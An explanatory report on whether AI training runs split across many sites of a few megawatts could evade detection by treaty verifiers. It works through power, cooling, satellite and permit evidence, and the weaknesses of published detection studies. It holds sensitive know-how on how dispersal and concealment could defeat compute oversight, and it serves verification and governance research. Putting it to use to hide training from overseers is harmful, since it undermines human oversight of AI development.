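# Can AI training sites of a few megawatts hide among existing data centers and commercial buildings?

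## Dispersed training runs and the power they draw

AI developers train a model by running large amounts of data through specialised chips and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, after each batch. Training the largest models takes 100,000 chips or more for months, in data centers that use about as much electricity as a city. Many proposals for regulating AI rely on this concentration, because a government can monitor a handful of enormous sites fairly easily. A dispersed training run would weaken these proposals by training one model on chips at many separate sites, which exchange updates over ordinary networks. Each site might draw only a few megawatts, about as much as a large hospital or a mid-sized factory. Whether a regulator or treaty inspector (a "verifier") could distinguish these sites from their neighbours is disputed, and the answer depends largely on their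 electricity use.

### Why training sits in a few large places

In ordinary training, groups of chips divide each batch of data among themselves. Each group computes how the model's parameters should change (the gradient), and all the groups combine their results before the next batch begins. The gradient is as large as the model, so they have to exchange an enormous amount of data. Epoch AI, a research organisation, calculates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, this way would take about 5,000 years over a home connection of 60 megabits per second.

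Builders put AI chips close together. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 of them in a cabinet a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, while racks without AI hardware commonly draw about 10 kilowatts.

Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that companies have begun to link separate campuses, mainly because power and cooling run short in any one place. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers about 1,000 km apart at over 96% of the speed it had reached in one. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites on a private fibre network. Even the smallest site would draw 300 megawatts, far too much to hide in a business park. Epoch AI still expects companies to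 prefer a single campus where they can get one, because each added link can fail and each site needs its own permits.

Those commercial reasons matter little to someone who is breaking a ban, a point Scher and Thiergart (2024) make about states in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. With no restrictions, large runs will probably stay in a few large data centers. Under an agreement that prohibits large runs, a violator has a motive to spread them out, and a state could easily pay for a 20-way split even if it cost 30% more.

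### Training with little communication

Low-communication training lets sites synchronize less often. Each site trains a full copy of the model on its own share of the data for many steps. The sites then exchange only the net changes to their copies, usually compressed, average them, and resume training from the shared result. In the 2023 experiments that introduced the DiLoCo method, sites could train alone for up to 500 steps with a small loss of quality, which requires about 500 times less traffic than synchronizing after every step. Google researchers have continued this work, for example in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026).

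The largest published run of this kind, by total computation, is Covenant-72B. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model of 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments), with up to 20 participants at a time, each running at least eight Nvidia B200 chips on an ordinary internet connection. The participants alternated between 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of exchanging results, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. The model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as many tokens. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, called it a model one would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024.

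Others claim the record for parameter count. 0G Labs (2026) cites a 107-billion-parameter model from July 2025 in a press release, and Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a 100-billion-parameter run on 48 older chips. Parameter count is a poor measure here, because the Orion run stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, which by the same rule is about one seven-hundredth of the computing in Covenant-72B.

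### From chips to megawatts

Analysts usually measure AI computing capacity in "H100-equivalents", converting mixed hardware into numbers of Nvidia H100s, a data center chip from 2022. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a data center with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, or 1.2 kilowatts per chip. This figure includes the chip itself and its share of the server's processors, memory, fans and networking. Rounding up to 1.3 kilowatts allows some power for storage and the network between servers. At that rate, 100,000 H100s need 130 megawatts of IT load, which is the power drawn by servers, storage and network equipment, excluding cooling and electrical losses.

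A training run on 100,000 H100s is large. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used roughly that many H100-equivalents to train Grok 4, its 2025 flagship model.

Now divide the 130 megawatts among 26 sites with 5 megawatts of IT load each. Every site holds about 3,850 chips (5,000 kilowatts divided by 1.3). This 26-site run is the standing example for everything that follows. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Real runs reach only part of that, and Epoch AI's planning convention is 30% utilization for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

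100,000 chips × 10^15 operations per second × 0.30 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10^26 operations

That is about half of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 (5 × 10^26), and some 550 times the computing in Covenant-72B.

The factor of 550 matters because nobody has publicly demonstrated a dispersed run anywhere near this size, and a sceptic can fairly say that the example assumes the engineering would work. But the number of sites rises only from about 20 to 26. Most of the growth is within each site, from eight chips to 3,850, where the chips have fast local links and can use ordinary training methods.

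Adding sites also lowers the quality of the model. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5, and a naive extension of that trend gives a factor of 6 at 10,000 sites. At 26 sites the trend gives about 1.9, so the example run would still produce a model about as good as one trained with 1.4 × 10^26 operations in a single data center. With the 30% penalty that Scher and Thiergart use, the figure is 2.0 × 10^26, but they chose 30% to illustrate what a state could afford and did not measure it.

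Epoch AI doubts that the small companies and volunteers who train models over the internet, and who must collect chips from many owners, will gather frontier amounts of computing this decade. A state that already had 100,000 H100s would instead need to find places to put them. That many chips would be about 0.6% of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025.

The power figures in the example also depend on the chip generation. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that computing per watt improves by about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, each of the 26 sites would need only about 2 megawatts to do the same work two years later.

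### What the meter shows

A utility meter at the property line measures the whole building's electricity use, including chillers, pumps, lighting and the losses in transformers and backup batteries. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness, or PUE, a facility's total energy use divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. A site with 5 megawatts of IT load draws 5.5 megawatts at a PUE of 1.1, 6.5 at 1.3 and 7.5 at 1.5.

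Epoch AI's cost figures for the 10-gigawatt scenario, $12 million per megawatt of IT capacity and $90 billion in total, imply 7.5 gigawatts of IT equipment. The ratio of total power to IT power (PUE) is therefore 1.33. That ratio is for planning capacity, and the yearly average would normally be lower because chillers run less in cool weather. A PUE of 1.3 is a reasonable working value. At that value, each example site would draw 6.5 megawatts in total, and all 26 would draw 169 megawatts.

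A verifier has to estimate the number of chips from the power reading without knowing the PUE. Even if the verifier knows that the building holds only H100 servers running at full power, a reading of 6.5 megawatts could mean about 4,500 H100s in an efficient building (PUE 1.1) or about 3,300 in an inefficient one (PUE 1.5).

### How large is five megawatts?

Scher and Thiergart equate 6 megawatts with the average demand of about 5,500 American homes. The table uses that ratio to convert the metered load into a number of homes, and compares the result with the data center campus that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, which its builder plans to expand to 1.2 gigawatts.

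| IT load | H100s at 1.3 kW each | Metered load at PUE 1.3 | Equivalent US homes | Share of Abilene as planned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 MW | 770 | 1.3 MW | 1,200 | 0.1% |
| 5 MW | 3,850 | 6.5 MW | 6,000 | 0.5% |
| 20 MW | 15,400 | 26 MW | 24,000 | 2% |

A verifier would be looking at buildings, so they make a better comparison than homes. American offices use very roughly 15 kilowatt-hours per square foot a year, so a tower of a million square feet averages about 1.7 megawatts. A hospital of the same size uses perhaps twice that. One megawatt is therefore unremarkable in any city. Five megawatts is more than most single buildings draw but ordinary for a big hospital complex, a university campus or a mid-sized factory. Twenty megawatts is on the scale of heavy manufacturing and large airports.

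Today's largest AI data centers are far larger than sites of a few megawatts. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* lists the Colossus 2 system as having 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300 chips. That is about 140 times as many chips as at one example site, and each is considerably faster than an H100. At Abilene, another large site, satellite images clearly show rows of cooling equipment around the buildings, and Epoch AI argues that cooling equipment of this size makes such projects very difficult to keep secret.

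### Hyperscale, colocation and enterprise

Data centers differ in who owns them and who knows what is inside. A hyperscale data center serves one very large cloud or AI company, such as Google or Microsoft, and draws from tens of megawatts to more than a gigawatt. The operator of a colocation data center sells space, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own servers, so the company that pays the utility is usually not the one that decides what the servers do. Enterprise data centers belong to organisations whose main business is not computing, such as banks, hospitals, universities and ministries. They range from a server room on one floor of an office to a separate hall that draws several megawatts.

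A 5-megawatt site would be unusually large for an enterprise server room but not for a colocation tenant or a bank's main data center. Inside a hyperscale campus, its power draw would not be noticeable in the total, though a verifier would have the campus on its list from the start. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts. The number of smaller ones is much harder to estimate.

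### Computing, AI hardware, training

"Could a verifier detect the site?" bundles together three questions, and people who disagree about the answer are sometimes answering different ones.

Identifying a large computing load means distinguishing it from factories, cold stores, hospitals and other buildings that draw a few megawatts. The useful evidence is the building's load signature (the pattern of its power draw over time), its cooling plant and its owner's stated use for it.

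A verifier who has established that a building is full of servers must still determine whether they are AI hardware, and most computing hardware is not. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data center power went to work other than AI, though that share has surely fallen since. Power per rack and liquid cooling help identify AI hardware, but some H100 servers use air cooling, so the absence of liquid cooling does not rule a site out.

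The chips used for training also answer users' requests, which engineers call inference and a treaty might well allow. Scher and Thiergart think it is likely difficult to tell what chips are doing from non-invasive measures such as power consumption when the opponent is a capable state. Training and inference also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model produces many attempts at a problem and learns from their scores, so much of the work is inference. INTELLECT-2, a dispersed run of this type by the company Prime Intellect, used four times as much computing to generate attempts as on the nodes that updated the model.

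Even a firm yes to this last question may not establish a violation. One site in the example performs about 10^25 operations in 100 days. If an agreement set its limit at 10^26, each site would reach only about a tenth of the limit in that time, and the verifier would have to show that at least ten sites were working on the same model.

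## The view that small sites cannot be told from ordinary buildings

A verifier has to find a group of sites before it can check what they are training. Some researchers expect this search to fail because a small computing site looks like many ordinary buildings from above and has a similar electricity bill. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the Existential Risk Observatory, make the most detailed case for this view in *How to Catch a GPU*. They examine how small a facility can get before each method of enforcing an AI agreement stops working, and they call that size the method's "enforcement breaking point".

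### Why the search fails before other kinds of enforcement

An agreement that controls hardware needs new chips to go from the factory into monitored buildings and to follow the rules once there. Koopmanschap and Barten think a verifier could achieve both even if the agreement set a very low limit on computing. Inspectors monitor chips individually, so a small violation is not much harder to catch than a large one, and as a last resort they can cut the power to the whole building. Governments could track the production of new chips or, at worst, halt it, because TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. A lower limit makes this work more expensive, but it doesn't become impossible at any particular size.

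Undeclared chips that someone already owns become harder to find as the limit falls, because each site gives off weaker signals and more ordinary buildings are the same size. Secret chip factories might also become feasible at a low enough limit, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a factory to be larger and easier to find than the computing sites that would matter by then. They conclude that the search for hidden capacity is the part of enforcement most likely to fail first, which would leave inspectors seeing only the chips that owners choose to show them.

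### 10,000 H100-equivalents

Koopmanschap and Barten allow about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, so a site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which the site removes with rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants. Such equipment is economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The servers need only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Rows of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building would therefore look odd in a satellite image. This clue is weaker where the servers occupy part of a much larger building.

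Power records are less useful for identifying sites this small. A training site's load is high and hardly changes between day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. But smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock, and large hospitals, university campuses and cryptocurrency mines draw similar amounts of power. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. Pilz and Heim estimate that 335 to 1,325 ordinary data centers worldwide were above 10 megawatts in 2023. A utility would know it had a 10-megawatt customer but could not tell from the size of the load that the customer was running AI chips.

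### 1,000 H100-equivalents

Manufacturers' standard designs for data centers of about 1 megawatt use air-cooled chillers instead of the cooling towers found at larger sites. These chillers are long metal boxes on the roof or on a pad beside the building, and hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-sized offices have the same boxes. Only 3% of the nearly six million commercial buildings in the United States have central chillers, but a search for them would still leave about 180,000 candidates.

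Koopmanschap and Barten expect the site's power record to blend in with those of large hospitals, hotels, cold stores, telephone exchanges and supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration. Supermarkets are a doubtful match. They use very roughly 50 kilowatt-hours per square foot a year, so a store of 50,000 square feet averages less than 300 kilowatts, well below a few megawatts. The other buildings are more plausible matches, at least the larger ones.

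The paper estimates that 1,325 to 30,000 data centers worldwide exceed 1 megawatt. This range comes from two other estimates, since the number above 1 megawatt must lie between the number above 10 megawatts and the number above 0.1 megawatts. The range should start at 335, the low end of the estimate for 10 megawatts. With a range that wide, it is hard to say whether a verifier would have a manageable number of sites to check.

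### 100 H100-equivalents

A site that draws 100 kilowatts fits inside a 12-metre container. Its outdoor cooling units look like the packaged air conditioners on 43% of American commercial buildings, so a satellite image shows nothing distinctive. Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures, but only of the same exterior, and a state can bar them from its airspace.

A site's power record does not help identify it either. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the site with commercial customers that have refrigeration, telecoms equipment or round-the-clock operations, and write that the United States has millions of these. The table they cite counts buildings by floor area and contains no electrical loads, and there cannot be millions of such customers averaging 100 kilowatts. American commercial customers together buy roughly 1,400 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 160 gigawatts, which would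 supply only 1.6 million customers at 100 kilowatts each. The actual number must be lower, because much of the electricity goes to larger and smaller customers whose loads are not flat. But even 50,000 similar customers would be far too many for a verifier to inspect.

Some proposed limits are lower still. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a group of countries in limiting the size of training runs. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, monitoring under this proposal would start at 16 H100s, which have an IT load of about 21 kilowatts. The 10,000-chip site that satellites can probably find has 625 times as many chips. Another proposal, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, would ban computing clusters above 10^19 operations per second, or about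 10,000 H100s, and require licences from about 100 H100s upwards. The ban would therefore start at roughly the size where detection begins to fail, and the licensing requirement at about a hundredth of that size.

### Clymer's classifier

Most of the evidence that satellite images can reveal data centers above 10 megawatts comes from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), an open-source project for recognising data centers in such images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the classifier identified every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Those four had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts, and at least one of the smallest was a university cluster.

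Four misses prove very little, because a classifier that finds half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in 16. One that finds a tenth of them would miss all four about two-thirds of the time. By the usual 95% standard, the result rules out only detection rates above about 53%. None of the four sites was between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the result also gives no direct evidence about sites of that size.

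The perfect score above 10 megawatts is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many large facilities were in the sample. The classifier's true sensitivity (the share of such sites it flags) could be as low as 74% if there were ten, or 90% if there were 30. They also leave out the false positive rate, the share of other facilities that the classifier wrongly flags. This rate matters at least as much, because a classifier that flagged every building would also find every large data center.

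Epoch AI's satellite work is a second source of evidence, but it does not really test how well analysts can search for sites. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* estimates that a site has 16 megawatts of IT power and 20,000 H100-equivalents, and counts 17 cooling units on the roof of an unfinished building. Images can therefore reveal a good deal about a site not far above the 10-megawatt line. But according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the organisation also finds sites through news and its own earlier research. Recognising a data center that a newspaper has already reported is much easier than picking it out from every building in a country.

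The catalogue's coverage is also not a detection rate. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's estimate that the catalogue held 15% of the AI computing delivered worldwide as of November 2025. Epoch AI was looking for the largest sites, so most of the remaining 85% is computing it had not yet catalogued, rather than computing it had looked for and missed. Nobody knows how much of it a determined search would miss.

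### Where a five-megawatt site falls

Each site in the 26-site example has 3,850 H100s, which puts it below 10,000 chips, in the range where Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to become much harder. But the site sizes they analysed are a factor of ten apart, and this one falls between two of them. A site this size is at the bottom of the range in which cooling towers are economic, so it may or may not have them. Clymer's sample also has a gap at this size. The claim that a verifier could not find such a site is therefore an interpolation, and the published evidence includes no test at that size.

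The power needed for computing equivalent to 10,000 H100s depends on the chips used. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip and a PUE of 1.3, a site with 10,000 actual H100s would draw about 17 megawatts at the meter, well above the 10 megawatts that Koopmanschap and Barten assume. Newer chips need less power for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts of IT power today, or 1.2 kilowatts each, and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts in 2028, or 0.44 kilowatts each. At the 2028 ratio, 10 megawatts of IT power would support nearly 23,000 H100-equivalents.

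The size at which a site can be told from ordinary buildings is better stated in megawatts than in H100-equivalents, because cooling equipment and power records depend on watts. If that threshold stays at 10 megawatts, the amount of computing that fits below it will grow with each generation of chips. This supports the pessimists more strongly than their choice of 10,000 H100-equivalents suggests.

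### One hidden site and twenty-six

All these breaking points assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think a verifier could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding 100,000 in one place would be difficult. They also think concealment can remove the power record altogether, at any scale. Even without concealment, a treaty verifier may not get the record, because it would need cooperation from utilities in the country under suspicion. The paper's pessimism about power data applies less to a regulator working in its own country, which is in a much better position.

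There may well be enough undeclared chips for a run like the one in the example. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. They guess that further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for, ten times what the example needs. Dispersal also helps the violator by replacing one facility that would be difficult to hide with 26 that are each below the 10,000-chip mark.

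However, all 26 sites have to stay hidden, and the paper considers only one facility at a time. If a verifier has a 10% chance of flagging each site, independently of the others, the probability of flagging at least one is 1 − 0.9^26, or about 94%. At 5% per site, it is 74%. A classifier that missed all four of Clymer's small facilities could easily have a sensitivity of 10%, so his result is compatible with a search that nearly always flags at least one site in a dispersed run.

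Assuming that each site's chance of detection is independent favors the verifier, because sites built to the same design will tend to escape for the same reason. The verifier would also have to pick out a flagged site from a list full of innocent buildings. But the whole run would not necessarily escape just because most of its sites would.

Dispersal also undermines one of the paper's reasons for discounting network surveillance. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the distinctive traffic of training, in which chips exchange their updates, stays on a network inside the building. That is true of an ordinary cluster, but the sites in a dispersed run have to exchange updates over outside networks, even if they do so rarely. This traffic may still be very hard to recognise among everything else a data center sends.

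### How far the argument goes

Koopmanschap and Barten's largest omission is infrared imaging. They put it in one category with ordinary satellite images and then analyse only the visible shape of the cooling equipment. Wasil and colleagues, in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), call infrared particularly promising for finding concealed data centers, because computing hardware gives off so much heat. Scher and Thiergart add that a data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, since its chips run and need cooling constantly. Infrared might therefore do better than Koopmanschap and Barten's breaking points suggest, although a steady temperature would distinguish a data center from an office better than from a factory that never closes.

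Scher and Thiergart are themselves close to the pessimistic view about ordinary satellite images. They think AI data centers are unlikely to be distinguishable from other data centers in these images, and that data centers may be hard to tell from other industrial buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that some of their evidence is thin. They write that the figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single open-research analysis, which shows that sites of that size can be detected but does not rule out detecting smaller ones. More effort might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished abilities. They also suggest combining methods, since a building that looks normal may still draw an abnormal amount of power, but they do not estimate how much this would help.

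Their ranking of the problems is more convincing than their figure for the size at which a search stops being worthwhile. Wherever that threshold lies, signals weaken as sites shrink, and there are more ordinary buildings of similar size. People who are optimistic about verification accept a version of this. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a proposed agreement between the United States and China whose designers, the AI Futures Project, expect to locate 98.5% of existing chips. But the essay also says that agreements between states that distrust each other become impossible once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

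The disagreement is mostly about whether a verifier has to rely on identifying the building. Baker and colleagues argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that whistleblower programmes and checks on the chain of custody of chips could be effective even if a developer split its work among fairly small clusters.

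## The view that several weak signals together can find them

Koopmanschap and Barten set their breaking points for one detection method at a time, and on any single measure a site of a few megawatts resembles many innocent buildings. Large hospitals use as much electricity, many factories run all night, and plenty of warehouses have few staff. But hospitals employ hundreds of people and warehouses use very little power, so a building with a hospital's electricity use and a warehouse's staff is unusual. Optimists about verification think searching for such combinations could find sites that no single method would.

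### Layered schemes and undeclared sites

Most detailed proposals for verifying AI agreements combine methods. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six include satellite surveillance and five include monitoring of power consumption.

Wasil and colleagues describe ten methods and sort them by how much cooperation they need. A state can use satellites, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers without the suspected country's permission. Inspections need that country's consent, and tracking or reporting functions inside chips need rules for manufacturers. They compare combining the methods to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, where the solid part of one slice covers the holes in another. They concede that the methods needing no permission have trouble detecting a violator that spreads its computing across several smaller sites.

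In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) assume that dispersed training will work with little loss of efficiency, so verification has to cover small data centers as well as large ones. They still expect rules on data center computing to become verifiable after about five years of serious effort. Their scheme, which uses special hardware inside data centers and a secure facility that both sides have checked, could establish what a known site is computing but would not find an unknown one. They expect satellite images and intelligence operations to show a state's activities in broad terms, such as its investment in power and computing, which is much easier than finding one 5-megawatt building.

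*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, proposes six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters attached to chips, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Its scope includes thousands of chips under one owner at many locations, so it covers the 26-site example. Taps and sensors work only where a verifier has installed them, so finding an undeclared site depends on staff, intelligence agencies and the trail of the chips. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, public information and inspections of suspect sites as supplements, because each is either narrow or clearly possible to evade.

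Most of the redundancy in these schemes therefore applies to declared sites. Baker and colleagues point out that a violator will exploit the part of a scheme least likely to catch it, so the overall chance of detection is roughly that of the weakest part. Three extra layers of monitoring at declared data centers add very little if hidden data centers are easy to run. The table lists the evidence a verifier could still use at an undeclared site.

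| Evidence | What it can show at a few megawatts | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utility records | A new connection, its size and the load over time | The host state controls access |
| Building and electrical permits | Transformers, cooling plant, generators and the owner's stated use | Publication varies by place, and the owner supplies the details |
| Satellite and aerial images | Cooling units, generators, heat, trucks and parked cars | Servers in an existing building may leave no distinctive sign |
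| Challenge inspections | The servers and chips themselves | Each visit needs consent and a reason to choose that building |
| Insiders | What the site is for | A small site has few of them |

Unlike the other rows in the table, inspections can settle the question. The 3,850 H100s at one example site would fill about 480 eight-chip servers, which an inspector could hardly mistake for anything else. The weaker signals only have to produce a list short enough for inspectors to work through. Scher and colleagues suggest that a verifier might inspect every aluminum smelter to make sure none has become a secret data center. This is feasible because a country has few smelters, but it has far too many warehouses to inspect them all. The New START nuclear treaty, which Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent, provided for 18 inspections a year. At that rate, inspectors could not visit all 26 sites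 in a year even if they had the addresses.

### Independent and correlated signals

Suppose a verifier has a list of 10,000 buildings with no AI training site, and three tests that each flag one in ten of them. If the tests are independent, meaning that a building flagged by one test is no more likely than any other to be flagged by the next, all three will flag only one building in 1,000, which leaves about 10 on the list. If all three tests respond to the same underlying fact, they will flag the same 1,000 buildings, and the second and third tests won't shorten the list.

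Electricity use, waste heat and cooling equipment give nearly the same information, because the electricity becomes the heat that the equipment removes. If the verifier already knows that a building draws 6 megawatts, an infrared image showing a lot of heat adds little. The image is still useful when the power record is missing or false, so correlated signals are good substitutes for one another even though they are not independent evidence. Staff numbers, deliveries and the use stated on a permit have other causes, so they usually add more.

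Requiring several signals at once also means missing more hidden sites. If each of three tests independently flags 80% of hidden sites, and the verifier acts only when all three agree, about 51% of those sites stay on the list (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). For the 26-site run, that is about 13 sites on average, enough to start an investigation. A single hidden site has about an even chance of staying on the list. A verifier could miss fewer sites by scoring each building on all the evidence instead of requiring a positive result on every test, but the list would be longer. Its length depends on how many innocent buildings there are.

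### A warehouse with a six-megawatt connection

A 100,000-square-foot warehouse might have a new 6-megawatt grid connection, a load that hardly changes between day and night, few workers, and no apparent shipments of products. At a PUE of 1.3, the connection could supply about 3,550 H100s, slightly fewer than one site in the 26-site example would have.

American warehouses use very roughly 6 kilowatt-hours per square foot a year, so an ordinary one of this size would average about 70 kilowatts. The new connection can supply more than 80 times that. A connection this large makes ordinary storage very unlikely, but the building could be a large cold store, a charging depot for electric trucks, a factory, a cryptocurrency mine or a data center.

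The flat load is evidence against the depot, because trucks charge when they return from work, and against any factory that winds down at night. The small staff is evidence against most other factories. Cold stores and highly automated factories still need trucks to deliver and collect goods, so the lack of a product is evidence against both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tells analysts looking for data centers that a large building with only trucks or loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse. Here the verifier would look for a supposed warehouse without trucks.

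Most of the remaining candidates are ordinary data centers, cryptocurrency mines and large telephone exchanges. Like training sites, they are buildings full of electronics, so they have flat loads, small staffs and no visible product. The signals that worked well for ruling out factories and cold stores are strongly correlated within this group, and collecting more of them would not separate a training site from a bank's servers.

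The owner's stated use of the building may still help identify a site. A commercial data center normally has customers and a company that acknowledges running it. If the permits are for storage but everything else suggests computing, that mismatch is a much better reason for an inspection than the load alone. If the owner openly calls the building an ordinary data center, there is no such mismatch, and the verifier needs evidence about the hardware or the tenants.

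Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence first with a request for clarification, then with a focused investigation, and finally with a demand for a temporary shutdown. This approach suits this case because the owner of a real cold store could answer the first request in an afternoon.

However, the verifier should not require a constant draw of 6 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the AI data centers it tracks use 60–80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. For this warehouse, that would be 3.6 to 4.8 megawatts.

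### When the utility record is missing

Two of the four facts about the warehouse, the size of its grid connection and how its power use varies over time, come from the utility's records, which a treaty verifier may not get. Without them, the verifier knows only that the warehouse has few staff and little traffic, which is true of any half-empty warehouse. Infrared images could partly replace the records if they can detect a few megawatts of heat from a single building.

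Even in a cooperative country, the utility's meter does not record power that a site generates for itself. But on-site generation creates other evidence, because gas turbines need fuel and have exhaust stacks, and in the United States their owners need air-quality permits. 404 Media describes how Epoch AI combined turbine permits, land-use maps and images of cooling equipment to estimate the computing capacity of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, which uses hundreds of megawatts. A plant of a few megawatts would be much less conspicuous, since some hospitals and factories also generate their own power. Permits also don't help a foreign verifier if the violating state issues them and keeps them secret.

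### How Epoch AI finds data centers

Epoch AI combines several kinds of evidence to build its public catalogue of AI data centers. Its researchers take leads from news and other public sources and follow them up using satellite images and local permits. For example, after *The New York Times* reported Amazon data centers in Mississippi, they searched images of Madison County for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings there with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

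They look for three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Air-quality permits often list the number and capacity of the generators. For the Abilene campus, six sources on total power gave estimates between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and they settled on 147. Combining sources helps measure a site that someone has already found.

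While searching a business park in Ohio for part of Prometheus, the researchers also found Amazon and Microsoft data centers that they had not been looking for. This is closer to what a verifier would have to do, although the sites belonged to very large companies and were in a place where the researchers already expected to find a data center.

The three features become less reliable at a few megawatts. A 6-megawatt building may need only transformers on an ordinary local power line, not its own substation. The Federation of American Scientists cautions that small and medium data centers may occupy existing buildings and lack the clear visual signs of a hyperscale campus. Cooling equipment can be hard to see even at large data centers. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, though one such data center can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips.

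### What the catalogue leaves out

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the catalogue's 15% coverage in November 2025 consisted of 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had delivered. Epoch AI estimates coverage for December 3, 2026, at 46% of deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The catalogue now has 96 sites with a combined IT capacity of 15.1 gigawatts.

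Coverage has therefore tripled in about a year. Epoch AI's researchers mostly choose sites by computing capacity, concentrate on the United States and, with some exceptions, leave out data centers that opened before 2024. A 5-megawatt site would be a low priority for them even if its cooling units were clearly visible. Its absence from the catalogue is therefore weak evidence that a search designed for small sites would miss it.

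The catalogue's growth is not evidence that such a search would succeed, either. The 96 sites average about 157 megawatts of IT capacity, more than 30 times as much as one site in the 26-site example. Epoch AI acknowledges that it will miss data centers that no news story, rumour or database mentions, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing.

### The missing trial

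No published trial appears to have tested a search that combines signals on sites of a few megawatts. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) comes closest, with a screening model that uses several kinds of infrastructure data to pick out AI-oriented data centers. The study trains the model on sites with public evidence of AI use and labels the others unknown, since a data center may hold AI hardware without its operator announcing it. It then checks, on companies outside the training data, whether the group the model selects contains more confirmed AI sites than average. A verifier could use a ranking like this to decide where to send inspectors. But the model depends on what operators disclose about their facilities, and the operator of a hidden site would disclose nothing or give false information.

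*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter can detect training inside a workload the operator has declared as inference. This signal comes from a declared site, so it would be useful only after the search had found the building.

Computer security offers a discouraging precedent. An AI security engineer interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) described years of attempts to automatically flag anomalous server or browser behaviour, and said "we never really succeeded at that". The comparison is loose, because there are far fewer buildings than browser sessions and an inspector can walk into a building. But innocent buildings also vary a great deal, so a search for anything odd will flag many of them.

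A regulator could run the missing trial fairly cheaply. It could merge the utility, permit and satellite records for every building in one region that draws more than a megawatt, remove the names, and check how high the small data centers it already knows about rank on the combined score. In one respect, this would be easier than finding hidden sites, because nobody built those data centers to escape notice.

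## The view that chips, purchases and staff leave a better trail

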